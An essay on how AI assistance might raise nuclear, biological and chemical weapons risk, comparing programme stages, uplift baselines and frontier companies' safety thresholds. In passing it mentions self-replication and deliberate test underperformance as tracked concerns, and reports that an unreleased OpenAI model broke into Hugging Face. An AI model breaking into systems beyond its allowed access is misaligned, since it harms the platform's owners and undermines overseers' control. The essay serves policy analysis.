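# How AI nuclear proliferation risk compares with biological and chemical risk

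## Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and what AI help means

Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons are the classic weapons of mass destruction, and AI developers now check whether a powerful model could help someone obtain one before they release it. The leading companies began publishing rules for this in late 2023. According to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, those rules commonly group the three weapons with radiological ones under the heading CBRN. Many analysts and companies think AI adds less to the danger of new nuclear weapons than to the danger of biological ones, and they place chemical weapons in between or group them with biological ones. Whether they are right depends on how people make each weapon, who wants it, how AI helps with the work, and what they mean by "nuclear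 risk".

### The weapons

A nuclear weapon draws its energy from splitting or fusing atomic nuclei. It destroys mainly through blast and heat, and its radiation also kills. Making one requires fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Nine states have nuclear arsenals: Britain, China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that these states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, with about 9,745 in military stockpiles for potential use and about 4,012 of those deployed with operational forces. SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that publishes the estimates, thinks that just over half of the deployed warheads are on ballistic missiles at high alert. A state's arsenal comes with missiles, aircraft, trained crews and a chain of command. A terrorist group with a single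 device would have little of that support and could use the device only once.

Biological weapons spread disease-causing organisms or toxins to harm people, animals or plants. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, in *Biological Weapons*, describes them as having two parts, an agent and a means of delivery. Past programmes worked on agents as different as smallpox and anthrax, and that difference matters more for this comparison than the category they share. People with smallpox can infect others, so deaths may continue far from the place of release and long after it. Anthrax does not normally pass between people, which limits the harm to those the attacker's own material reaches. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, counts an event as an epidemic only if a transmissible agent causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years, a definition that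 includes COVID-19 and excludes the anthrax letters of 2001. The scale of organisation also varies, from state programmes that built bombs, missiles and aircraft spray tanks for biological agents to individuals and small groups that have used such agents for crimes and assassinations.

Chemical weapons harm through the toxic action of a substance on the body. The main classes are choking agents such as chlorine, blister agents such as sulfur mustard, blood agents such as hydrogen cyanide, and nerve agents such as sarin. None of them multiplies or spreads like an infection, so the number of victims depends on how much the attacker has and how well it disperses. As the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons explains in *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, the Chemical Weapons Convention covers every toxic chemical, and every precursor from which someone could make one, unless the holder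 has it for a permitted purpose and in a quantity that fits that purpose. The same drum of chemicals can therefore be an industrial supply or a weapon, depending on what its owner intends, which makes it a clear example of a dual-use item, one with both legitimate and weapons applications. Toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce, fall under both the chemical and the biological treaty, so those two categories overlap, while nuclear weapons are more clearly separate.

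Radiological devices, or "dirty bombs", use ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. They are often grouped with nuclear weapons, but they are a different and far less lethal threat. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs*, most would not release enough radiation to kill anyone.

### Five stages of a weapons programme

Bajema and Zarka (2025) spent a year surveying and interviewing specialists about how AI might affect all three kinds of weapon. In *Revolution or Evolution?*, they divide the path to a weapon into five stages. Research and development builds the necessary knowledge and turns it into a workable process. Acquisition is the search for source materials, equipment and facilities. Production increases output from small trial quantities to the amounts needed. Weaponisation makes the product usable, which may mean stabilising an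 agent or designing, assembling and testing a device. Delivery brings the weapon to its target.

An actor who starts from nothing has to complete all five stages, so the overall chance of success is the chance of completing the first stage, multiplied by the chance of completing the second given success in the first, and so on. Suppose a group has a one in two chance of mastering the research, and a one in a thousand chance of then completing everything else. Its overall chance is one in two thousand. An AI system that made the research certain to succeed would double that to one in a thousand, and no further improvement in research help could raise it again. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) model biological misuse this way in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They point out that even very large help with the informational stages may do little to raise the overall chance while the physical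 stages remain very hard. In the nuclear case, the hard physical stage analysts usually have in mind is acquiring fissile material.

In the same model, when an actor can complete a stage in several ways, the chance that at least one works is higher than the chance for any single way. An analyst who multiplies the chances for only one route will therefore underestimate the overall danger. Anterola and colleagues think this applies to some stages of a biological attack. Comparing the weapons therefore involves how far each offers such alternatives, as well as how hard any one route is.

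### Uplift, and who receives it

Uplift is how much AI increases an actor's chance or speed of success, compared with the other tools the actor already has. A chatbot that repeats what a search engine would have found in the same time provides no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming.

The industry has not settled which baseline to use when measuring how much an AI model helps an attacker. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic used the online resources of 2023, so two reports of "significant uplift" may rest on different comparisons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) explains why a developer might choose a fixed year. If the baseline moves forward with the technology, each new model may look only slightly more helpful than the last, while the total help available to an attacker keeps growing.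 A fixed baseline shows that growth, but it becomes less realistic with time and may hold one company to a standard that its competitors have dropped.

It also matters whom the AI system helps. Novice uplift lets people with little training do what once took specialists, while expert uplift lets skilled people or state programmes do more than they could before. Bajema and Zarka use "uplift" only for novices and call the effect on experts "raising the ceiling", which can mislead readers who compare sources. In biology, the companies in the Frontier Model Forum agreed fully only on the need to measure help to low-skilled actors, though several also set thresholds for experts. "Expert" is also a broad label. Anterola and colleagues place a small team with doctorates and laboratory access in a different tier from a state programme, and the two differ far more in money, time and freedom from police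 interference than in knowledge.

The risk also depends on the kind of AI. General language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn from vast amounts of text and can explain, plan and troubleshoot in almost any field. Specialised scientific tools learn from curated data to do one technical job. The best-known example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Anterola and colleagues, following earlier work by Jonas Sandbrink, argue that language models mainly lower informational barriers, while biological design tools affect the design of the agent itself. Language models would then be the larger concern for novice uplift, and design tools for expert uplift.

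The division is rough. Bajema and Zarka expect well-funded states to build custom systems on private or classified data, and poorer states and non-state actors to rely on what is publicly available. But much specialised software is public. According to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by BISI, a British think tank, 23% of the best-performing biological tools had high potential for misuse, and most of those were fully open-source. Only 3% of the 375 biological tools surveyed had any safeguards. The technical distinction is also fading, because newer systems combine both approaches and language models can now operate other software for a user.

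All of this concerns capability, meaning what an actor could do with AI's help. Bajema and Zarka argue that writing on AI and biological weapons neglects intent, meaning what the actor chooses to do, and so exaggerates the danger. They note that information useful for causing biological harm has become easier to find over the past three decades, yet few non-state groups have moved from interest to action. Terrorists have mostly preferred familiar methods such as guns and explosives, which are easier to obtain and control. Even a government's decision to build biological weapons depends more on political will and appetite for risk than on technology.

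The historical record does support them, but it supports a weaker conclusion than they draw. Documented cases are few, and states hide their programmes. Intent also depends partly on capability. Righetti reports that the usual explanation for the absence of epidemic terrorism is technical difficulty, and that this difficulty is partly why so few people try. If so, a tool that makes success look achievable might lead to attempts that nobody would otherwise have made.

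### Expected harm

A simple formula brings these ideas together:

added expected harm = number of attempts × change in the chance of success × harm if successful

"Expected" here means an average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups a year attempt some kind of attack, that each has a 1% chance of success, and that a successful attack kills 1,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year. If AI raises the chance of success to 3%, the formula gives 10 × 0.02 × 1,000, or 200 more expected deaths a year.

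This form of the formula assumes that AI changes only the chance of success, but AI can change the other terms too. If the prospect of AI help also doubled the number of attempts to twenty, the expected toll would be 600 deaths a year, and AI would have added 500 of them instead of 200. Anterola and colleagues allow for this by calculating the full product with and without AI and subtracting. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a study of how wars outside the great-power rivalry could affect AI dangers, divides catastrophic terrorism into the same three parts. Where AI capabilities spread to new actors through such wars, it rates a higher success rate as highly likely, greater severity as a realistic possibility, and more frequent attempts as unlikely, though some disagree about the attempts.

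Righetti estimates that AI help would raise the risk in one narrow case, where an individual or a group of up to five engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. He asks what would happen if AI raised the share of science graduates able to make a virus from about 1% to 11%, and also helped with planning. He also assumes that the share of those able graduates who would try in a given year doubles, from about 0.03 to 0.06 per million. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from roughly 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These central figures do not multiply out exactly because he ran the model as a simulation over ranges of values. The resulting range is very wide. With AI help, the yearly chance of an epidemic runs from 0.15% to 13%, and the low end equals the central estimate without AI. Six subject experts and five forecasters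 with strong records reviewed the work, and their median estimate for the yearly chance with AI help was somewhat lower than his, at 0.6%.

Anterola and colleagues judge the evidence on biological risk too thin to support a numerical threshold, and they assign no values to the number of attempts or the harm. That is a reasonable position. The formula is poor at producing a reliable death toll, but it is good for showing which term two people disagree about, so that a dispute about one term isn't mistaken for a dispute about the whole. A weapon with terrible effects may still contribute little added harm if AI barely changes the chance of obtaining it. But a small change in probability can matter a great deal when the harm runs to millions of deaths.

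### Three meanings of nuclear risk

"Nuclear risk" can mean the risk that a terrorist group builds or steals a device, that a state acquires nuclear weapons for the first time, or that states that already have them go to war with each other. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) treats war and terrorism as separate classes of scenario, and the formula shows why this is necessary.

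It applies as it stands to the terrorist device. Some number of groups try, each has a small chance, and success means one explosion. A new nuclear state fits less well. Very few governments try, and a government that succeeds has not yet killed anyone. The harm comes later and indirectly, if the state uses its weapons, loses control of them, or frightens its neighbours into building their own. In a war between existing nuclear powers, nobody has to acquire anything, because the warheads are already on their missiles. Here the number of attempts becomes the number of serious crises, and the chance of success becomes the chance that a crisis ends in nuclear use.

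AI would help a terrorist group or an aspiring nuclear state with the five stages of making a weapon. In a crisis between nuclear powers, the concern is AI in the systems leaders use to receive warnings and make decisions. Bajema and Zarka report that several nuclear-armed states are already testing or using AI for early warning and targeting, which could raise the risk of escalation or miscalculation. "Proliferation", the spread of weapons to those who lack them, covers the terrorist device and the new nuclear state but not war between the existing powers.

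Much of the disagreement about AI and nuclear weapons comes from switching between these meanings. One analyst says that AI hardly changes nuclear risk because a terrorist still cannot get the uranium, while another says that the nuclear danger from AI is urgent because faster warning systems leave leaders less time to think. They can both be right, because they are describing different risks. Bajema and Zarka complain that attention to biology crowds out equally serious nuclear dangers, but their case rests largely on AI in command systems. They conclude that AI does not significantly reduce the cost or risk of a programme to make nuclear weapons. Switching meanings can also distort a risk estimate, as when someone multiplies the death toll of a war between large arsenals by the chance that a terrorist group builds one bomb, which could not kill that many people.

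## How AI companies and governments rank the three risks

AI companies publish safety policies that set out which dangerous abilities they look for in a new model and what they will do if they find one. The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, whose *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have adopted it. These policies are the best public record of how the industry ranks biological, chemical and nuclear risk. OpenAI's are the most worth reading closely, because the company first treated the risks together, later separated them, and gave some of its reasons.

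### How OpenAI set nuclear risk apart

OpenAI at first put all CBRN threats in a single category. Under the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, its plan for tracking and guarding against catastrophic risks, OpenAI (2023) rated its models' CBRN risk as low, medium, high or critical. As part of this work, it tested whether its models could help with nuclear threats. To assess o1, released in 2024, it had nine specialists in radiological and nuclear topics question a version not trained to refuse dangerous requests.

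In April 2025 OpenAI split the category between two lists in the second version of its rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The first list, "Tracked categories", covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI measures these abilities before it releases a model that might have them, and prepares safeguards in advance. The second list, "Research categories", covers abilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological capabilities on this list, along with concerns such as a model's ability to copy itself or to underperform deliberately in tests.

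The move left nuclear capability without the two thresholds, High and Critical, that each tracked category has. A model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry if it meaningfully helps a novice (anyone with a basic technical background) create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may not release such a model until it has safeguards in place. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can engineer a biological threat from start to finish without human help. In that case, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough. For nuclear capability, OpenAI promises only to heighten safeguards and consider further action in consultation with the US government. It still trains its models to refuse dangerous questions about building weapons, and it tests those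 refusals.

In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report, OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in biological and chemical risk, so it had to protect them before release. It had no nuclear rating that could have required the same protection.

OpenAI tracks biological and chemical risk as one category but gives priority to biological tests because biological threats could be more severe. It uses the results as indicators for both risks, so it tracks chemical risk without measuring it separately. Grouping the two this way does not show that AI adds equally to both.

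### Which criterion nuclear risk fails

OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: it is possible to identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible scenario leads to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
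- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome with existing tools, such as those of 2021, at the same scale, with the same kind of actor or for the same cost.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI did not state which of these criteria nuclear risk fails. It clearly meets the severity criterion, since one nuclear explosion in a city could kill many thousands of people.

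The most likely explanation is that nuclear risk is harder to measure than biological risk. OpenAI writes that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context", and says that some research categories need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously. Its biological tests, written by subject experts, cover critical and sensitive information at five stages, from the first idea to the release of an agent. An equally complete nuclear test would require information that experts are not allowed to share with the company.

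Whether nuclear risk is plausible and net new depends on who wants the weapon. A nuclear explosion by a terrorist group would be new, since no group has ever achieved one, but it is hard to see how a chatbot's advice could lead to one while the group has no fissile material. Advice could more plausibly lead to a weapon for a government, which may already have reactors, enrichment plants and trained engineers. But governments have been building nuclear weapons without AI since 1945, so the outcome is new only if AI makes a programme much faster, cheaper or harder to notice. OpenAI's definition of the nuclear capability fits the government case quite well, because it includes help that would significantly speed up the development of a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected".

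The result on the last criterion also depends on the actor. A terrorist's bomb would do its harm at once, while the harm from a new nuclear state comes later, if at all. Other governments therefore have time to respond with sanctions or negotiations, and a state may even dismantle its arsenal, as South Africa did.

Measurability is the only criterion that nuclear risk fails for every actor. That failure reflects the limits of what OpenAI can test and does not show that the risk is small. OpenAI mixes the two ideas in its own reasons, citing classified information, which limits testing, alongside the difficulty of getting fissile material and specialised equipment, which lowers the risk itself.

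OpenAI also applies severity unevenly. It ranks biology above chemistry, and nuclear research above radiological research, because the first of each pair could do more harm. If it applied that standard to all four, nuclear weapons would rank near the top. Only doubt about how much AI helps, or about whether the company can find out, can explain why they are off the tracked list.

### OpenAI's legal framework and the coming rewrite

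OpenAI repeated its reasons in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. This document defines risk much more broadly than the Preparedness Framework does. Its definition includes any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, and it covers attacks and accidents with all four kinds of CBRN material.

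The detailed provisions are narrower. OpenAI states that it builds safeguards "principally" against biological and chemical threats. It then sorts models into tiers by the help they could give:

- Tier 1 models offer little more than public sources do, or give experts minor help.
- Tier 2 models help novices create known biological or chemical threats.
- Tier 3 models enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, for which the only example is biological, or complete the engineering of a biological threat on their own.

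Under a literal reading of these definitions, a model that gave a government serious help with a nuclear programme might never be rated above the lowest tier. OpenAI would presumably act anyway, and it promises to keep developing nuclear scenarios and to consult national security officials. But it explains why it treats nuclear risk differently in almost the same words as in April 2025, although its models had become far more capable since then. Repeating the argument about fissile material is reasonable, because a more capable model still cannot produce uranium. The argument that expertise is scarce needs to be checked again with each generation of models, and OpenAI did not publish such a check with the framework.

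OpenAI is now revising its Preparedness Framework, Constantin reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the revision, neither related to nuclear weapons. One of the company's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and there is early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The planned changes concern monitoring, alignment and security during training.

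The old framework was still in force when OpenAI released Astra in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model Critical for cybersecurity, and its standard tests of whether the model can be tricked into giving harmful help cover biological, violence and cyber risks. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from training to release. OpenAI does not seem to have published a third version of the Preparedness Framework, so nuclear risk remains where the company put it in April 2025.

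### Other companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has moved in the same direction. The policy it adopted in May 2025 set thresholds for CBRN weapons as a group, but the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets them only for chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold covers models that significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use these weapons. The upper one covers models that could replace one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

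Anthropic limits the upper threshold to weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A chemical weapon could hardly do that because it does not spread from person to person. In practice, the upper threshold therefore covers biological weapons, although the policy's heading is "chemical/biological".

Nuclear weapons could still fall under another part of the policy, a threshold for AI that automates or dramatically accelerates the work of large research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Anthropic lists weapons development as an example, but its tests for this threshold currently cover only AI research. The company also kept some nuclear protection outside the thresholds, since it had already built a nuclear classifier with the US government.

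Anthropic wants its voluntary policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and it handles legal requirements separately. According to Anthropic, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for California's law, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore each have a legal document that covers all four types of threat and a policy of their own that sets thresholds only for biology and chemistry.

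Google DeepMind, the developer of Gemini, keeps CBRN risks in one category. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a single critical level for all of them. A model reaches it by giving "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. A lower level, new in this version, covers attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. The framework has no separate nuclear provision. Help with nuclear weapons could in principle bring a model to either level, but few actors with low or medium resources could make much use of it. A model would almost certainly reach the critical level through biology first.

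The 2025 policies of four other large developers are similarly divided. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats CBRN weapons as one capability. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* does too, and sets its threshold at expert-level instruction that would let a non-specialist reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. Instruction alone would not let a non-specialist do this with a nuclear weapon. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* limits its weapons thresholds to chemical and biological risks. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* refers to weapons of mass destruction in general but concentrates its tests and filters on biological and chemical weapons.

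| Company and document | Weapons in the thresholds | Nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical | Research category, no threshold |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Biological and chemical in the upper tiers | In the general definition only |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Chemical and biological | No threshold of its own |
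| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | All of CBRN | Included |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework, April 2026 | All of CBRN, as one group | No separate provision |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework, 2025 | All of CBRN, as one group | No separate provision |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework, 2025 | All of CBRN, as one group | No separate provision |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework, 2025 | Chemical and biological | No threshold |
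| xAI, Risk Management Framework, 2025 | Mainly biological and chemical | In general terms only |

The wording of a policy is a poor guide to how well a company protects its models. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies, ranked Anthropic first overall even though the thresholds in Anthropic's policy leave out nuclear weapons. It gave a failing grade to xAI, whose policy does mention weapons of mass destruction as a whole.

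### Laws and government assessments

The law is broader than company practice. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Its definition of those risks includes expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of 2025 sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Its four main risk categories are CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

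When a category combines four threats, a company can still focus most of its tests on one of them, as with OpenAI's tiers. The broad legal wording may therefore change what companies write more than what they test. Some newer proposals are explicitly about biology, such as AB 1864, a California bill on safeguards against AI-enabled biological threats, which OpenAI supports.

Governments have also given biology more attention in their programmes than in their definitions. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 asked for a study of how AI might assist CBRN threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but his administration kept the emphasis on biology. Its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 calls for testing frontier models for risks from CBRN and explosive weapons, and has a separate set of measures for biosecurity.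 The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main point of contact with AI companies on testing, gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as its leading examples of risk.

Britain's AI Security Institute follows the same pattern. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of 2025 has a chapter on chemistry and biology but none on nuclear weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by some thirty countries, covers biological and chemical weapons together in one section and has no matching section on nuclear weapons. It reports that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

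Public reports do not cover everything that governments do. In November 2024 the United States set up a taskforce to test AI models for national security risks, including risks to nuclear and radiological security. Its members included the Department of Energy, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Officials on the taskforce can study nuclear questions that a company could not, and they have good reason to keep the answers secret.

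### Lower risk, missing clearance or deference

The companies' arguments about fissile material and equipment are convincing reasons to consider nuclear risk lower for the actors the companies have in mind. OpenAI's High threshold concerns novices, and Google's concerns actors with low to medium resources. Even the "well-resourced" team in Anthropic's upper threshold has only millions of dollars and some recent PhDs. None of these actors could build the industrial plant that a nuclear programme normally needs. But the companies therefore decided much of the ranking when they chose which actors to worry about. Help to a government would rarely meet their thresholds, however useful it was, so a low ranking for nuclear risk is weak evidence about the danger of new nuclear states.

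Lack of clearance is also an obstacle. US law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government, so a company cannot just hire physicists to write a complete test. A model trained on public text will have seen little classified material, which is reassuring, but secrecy also prevents the company from checking how much the model could work out without that material. Still, OpenAI worked with nine nuclear specialists on o1, which shows that a company can study part of the problem. The difficulty of a full test explains OpenAI's lack of a firm threshold better than it would explain a decision not to test at all.

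Both points give AI companies reason to defer to governments on nuclear risk. States control the nuclear material, hold the secrets and employ most of the experts, whereas much of the relevant biological knowledge is held by universities and private laboratories. It makes sense that OpenAI plans to consult officials before deciding what to do about a nuclear finding. The drawback is that if a government tests a model and publishes nothing, the public cannot tell whether it found no danger or found one and kept it secret.

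All three explanations are probably true to some extent, and I would not read the companies' agreement as strong confirmation of the first.

The companies borrow from one another. OpenAI based its five criteria partly on Meta's framework and describes some of its reporting as parallel to Anthropic's, while Google cites OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies as part of the discussion that informed its own. The fact that several companies leave nuclear weapons out of their thresholds therefore doesn't mean that each studied the question separately and reached the same answer.

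## Materials and knowledge: where AI help meets its limit

The usual argument for ranking nuclear weapons below biological ones as an AI risk is that AI supplies knowledge, while most people who want a nuclear weapon lack fissile material. *AI and Cheap Weapons*, an online essay, frames this in terms of cost, arguing that AI can substitute for expert labour and so matters most for weapons whose main cost is expertise. A biological weapon requires a great deal of technical understanding, plus a modest laboratory and a starting agent, both of which even a non-state actor could afford. A nuclear weapon still carries the "irreducible physical costs" of enrichment and large-scale manufacturing, even if the expert advice is free.

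According to this argument, the limiting factor for nuclear weapons is material, while for biological and chemical weapons it is knowledge of a kind AI can pass on. The evidence for the nuclear claim is much stronger.

### How much fissile material a weapon takes, and what it costs

Uranium ore is widely available. But only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form a weapon needs, and separating it from the rest takes an industrial plant. Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, so a state has to make it in a reactor and then extract it from the radioactive fuel.

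The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plans its inspections around "significant quantities" of these materials. One significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. Low-enriched uranium contains less than 20% uranium-235, and a state would have to enrich it further to use it in a weapon.

Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that these figures are the approximate amounts at which the IAEA can no longer rule out a nuclear explosive, after allowing for losses in processing. People often mistake them for the minimum needed to make a bomb. The US Department of Energy makes different assumptions about the adversary and uses 4 kg for plutonium instead of the IAEA's 8 kg. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money.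 The choice of figure matters little for the comparison with biology, however, because a group with no reactor or enrichment plant would find 4 kg about as hard to get as 8 kg.

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, shows how much producing the material can cost. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts total spending to the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion in the dollars of the time. Oak Ridge, the main site for enriching uranium, received $1.19 billion and Hanford, which made plutonium, received $390 million, together about 84% of the total. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, received 4%.

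The share depends on what counts as production. The enrichment plants and Hanford alone come to 74%, while adding raw materials and heavy water to the full cost of both sites gives 90%. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, settles on "some 80%" and concludes that the bomb was arguably more an industrial project than a scientific one. He argues that Germany failed because it never came close to industrial production, even though its physicists were not very far behind in their understanding.

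If an AI system had cut the cost of Los Alamos and of the Manhattan Project's separate research budget by 90%, the project's total cost would have fallen by only about 7%. This understates the possible saving, because designing the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford was also knowledge work, and its cost is included in the figures for those sites. The United States also paid to develop several ways of producing fissile material at once, because nobody knew which would work best. A later programme could save money by choosing one.

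A nuclear programme would still need a great deal of money. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), then an advisory body to the US Congress, compared the costs of nuclear, biological and chemical programmes in *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*. It estimated that the cheapest open nuclear programme, making one bomb a year, would cost about $200 million, and a larger secret one 10 to 50 times as much. A large biological arsenal might cost less than $10 million, and a militarily useful chemical one tens of millions. These estimates are old, but the gaps between them are wide enough to remain even if the figures are well off. OTA called the difficulty of obtaining nuclear material the "greatest single obstacle" for most countries seeking nuclear weapons.

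The basic physics of nuclear weapons has been public since the 1940s, and OTA thought a determined state could reconstruct much of the design information that is still secret. AI can therefore add less to basic design knowledge than it could if that knowledge were new or hard to find.

Nuclear weapons also require a minimum amount of material. A tenth of the necessary uranium produces no nuclear explosion, whereas a group that makes only a tenth of the chemical or biological agent it planned may still kill people.

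### The obstacles at each stage

The five stages come from a one-year study in which Bajema and Zarka tried to find out in detail where AI meets these obstacles. They began with a literature review and interviews, then sent specialists a survey of about 150 questions covering all the stages for each weapon. Respondents answered only the parts that matched their expertise. Most of the core questions drew 20 to 42 answers on nuclear weapons, 29 to 53 on biological weapons and 17 to 34 on chemical weapons. Experts from government, universities and industry then met in a workshop to discuss the results and how things might develop over the next five to ten years.

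The study's findings rest on informed opinion, not experiments. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries, and the published findings use phrases such as "most respondents" and "strong consensus" instead of percentages, which would have shown how divided respondents were. AI models have become far more capable since the study appeared in September 2025, so its findings on physical obstacles, which change slowly, are likely to hold up better than those on AI's abilities.

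The table gives the main obstacles at each stage, drawing mostly on Bajema and Zarka's findings and OTA's older comparison.

| Stage | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Information (secret design details) and skill | Skill in experiments | Information, then skill |
| Acquisition | Fissile material | Material (dangerous agents) | Material (precursors in quantity) |
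| Production | Industrial plant | Skill | Skill, plant and safe handling |
| Weaponisation | Skill in precise engineering | Skill, and scarce information | Skill |
| Delivery | Industrial plant, if a state wants missiles | Skill, under unpredictable conditions | Skill, and enough material |

AI can help most with research and development, because much of the work is reading, calculation and design. Most respondents agreed that it could help with nuclear simulation and modelling, given good data. However, states with advanced arsenals have already refined their designs, and other states lack the classified data that would make such tools most useful. Governments had a similar worry about supercomputers in the 1980s, but OTA concluded that strict export limits on them would matter very little compared with limits on the technology for producing nuclear material.

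In biology, a majority thought AI could help people select or alter disease-causing organisms, but many added that living things are unpredictable and that a design must be tested in a laboratory before anyone knows whether it works. The chemists were more confident. They strongly agreed that AI can predict how toxic a substance will be and help design new ones, and many pointed out that such tools already exist.

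An AI system can help a state find suppliers of components, but it cannot supply uranium or plutonium. Bajema and Zarka expect AI to help inexperienced people work out what they need for a biological weapon, though controls on dangerous agents and screening of DNA orders remain obstacles to getting it.

Chemical weapons fall between nuclear and biological weapons. Many of their precursors are ordinary industrial supplies, though governments restrict others. Respondents thought AI would help a chemical programme most in acquiring materials and planning the chemistry, because it might suggest other suppliers or starting materials. But someone would still have to buy those materials, and large purchases are difficult.

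A report by the AI working group of the OPCW, the treaty body for chemical weapons, similarly lists four things that have held back illicit production: tacit knowledge, access to precursors, specialised equipment and supply chains (OPCW, 2026). It finds that AI can now help choose a route, reagents and reaction conditions. This reduces the planning work but leaves most of the supply problem in place.

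Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons differ most at the production stage. A nuclear programme needs an enrichment plant or reactor. Respondents thought AI might help engineers run and troubleshoot enrichment equipment, and that 3D printing might help with non-nuclear parts, but they doubted that either would help much with the most specialised components.

Microbes multiply, so a biological programme can start small and does not need a large stockpile. Respondents saw AI and automation as a major help in increasing output, especially for groups that already have money and equipment.

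OTA estimated that a substantial chemical capability would take hundreds of tons of agent. A terrorist attack needs far less, but every increase in scale means more precursors and more dangerous material to handle. AI can improve a process and give safety advice, but the people doing the work could still poison themselves. A small group can't skip protective measures as easily as a government that cares little about its workers, because an accident could kill the only people in the group who know how to do the work.

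**Weaponisation.** AI helps much less with biological weapons at this stage. The agent has to stay alive and effective outside the laboratory, and AI systems have little data to learn from because this work has few civilian uses. Getting the purity, stability and dispersal of a chemical weapon right still depends on hands-on experiments. In a nuclear programme, AI could improve designs and replace some physical tests with simulations, but it could not replace experience in assembling and maintaining the device.

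**Delivery.** AI could improve the guidance of a state's missiles, and it could help plan a chemical or biological attack, though weather and other conditions would remain hard to predict. For all three types of weapon, respondents considered operational planning and disinformation the most immediate uses of AI. Disinformation requires no weapon, because a false report of an attack can cause panic.

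Bajema and Zarka conclude that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning that it helps people who already have skills and resources more than it helps beginners. They expect it to change biological and chemical weapons more than nuclear ones over the coming decade. But in their account, a lack of practical skill holds back a novice in biology much as a lack of fissile material holds back a terrorist group that wants a nuclear bomb.

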